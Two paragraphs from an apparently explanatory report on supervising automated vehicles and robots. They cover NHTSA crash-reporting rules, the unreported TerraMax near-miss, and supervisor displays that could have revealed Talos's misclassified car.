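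Reporting rules for automated vehicles mainly cover crashes. The Standing General Order of NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report the most serious. TerraMax's drive towards the building would not have been reportable even on a public road, because the truck hit nothing. An operator that wants to learn from such incidents should therefore keep its own record of every stop, including those that prevented a crash, and of the hours driven, so that it can calculate a rate.

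Finally, the supervisor needs to see what the robot is about to do. Fletcher and colleagues report that DARPA's traffic drivers, who could not make eye contact with the driverless cars, watched the front wheels to judge where the cars would go next. The new Machinery Regulation requires that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine receive a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement. Video alone would not reveal many wrong targets in time. A screen that also showed the robot's target and labelled nearby objects could have shown Talos's supervisor a car labelled "static" and a planned path around its front, several seconds before either car was in danger.
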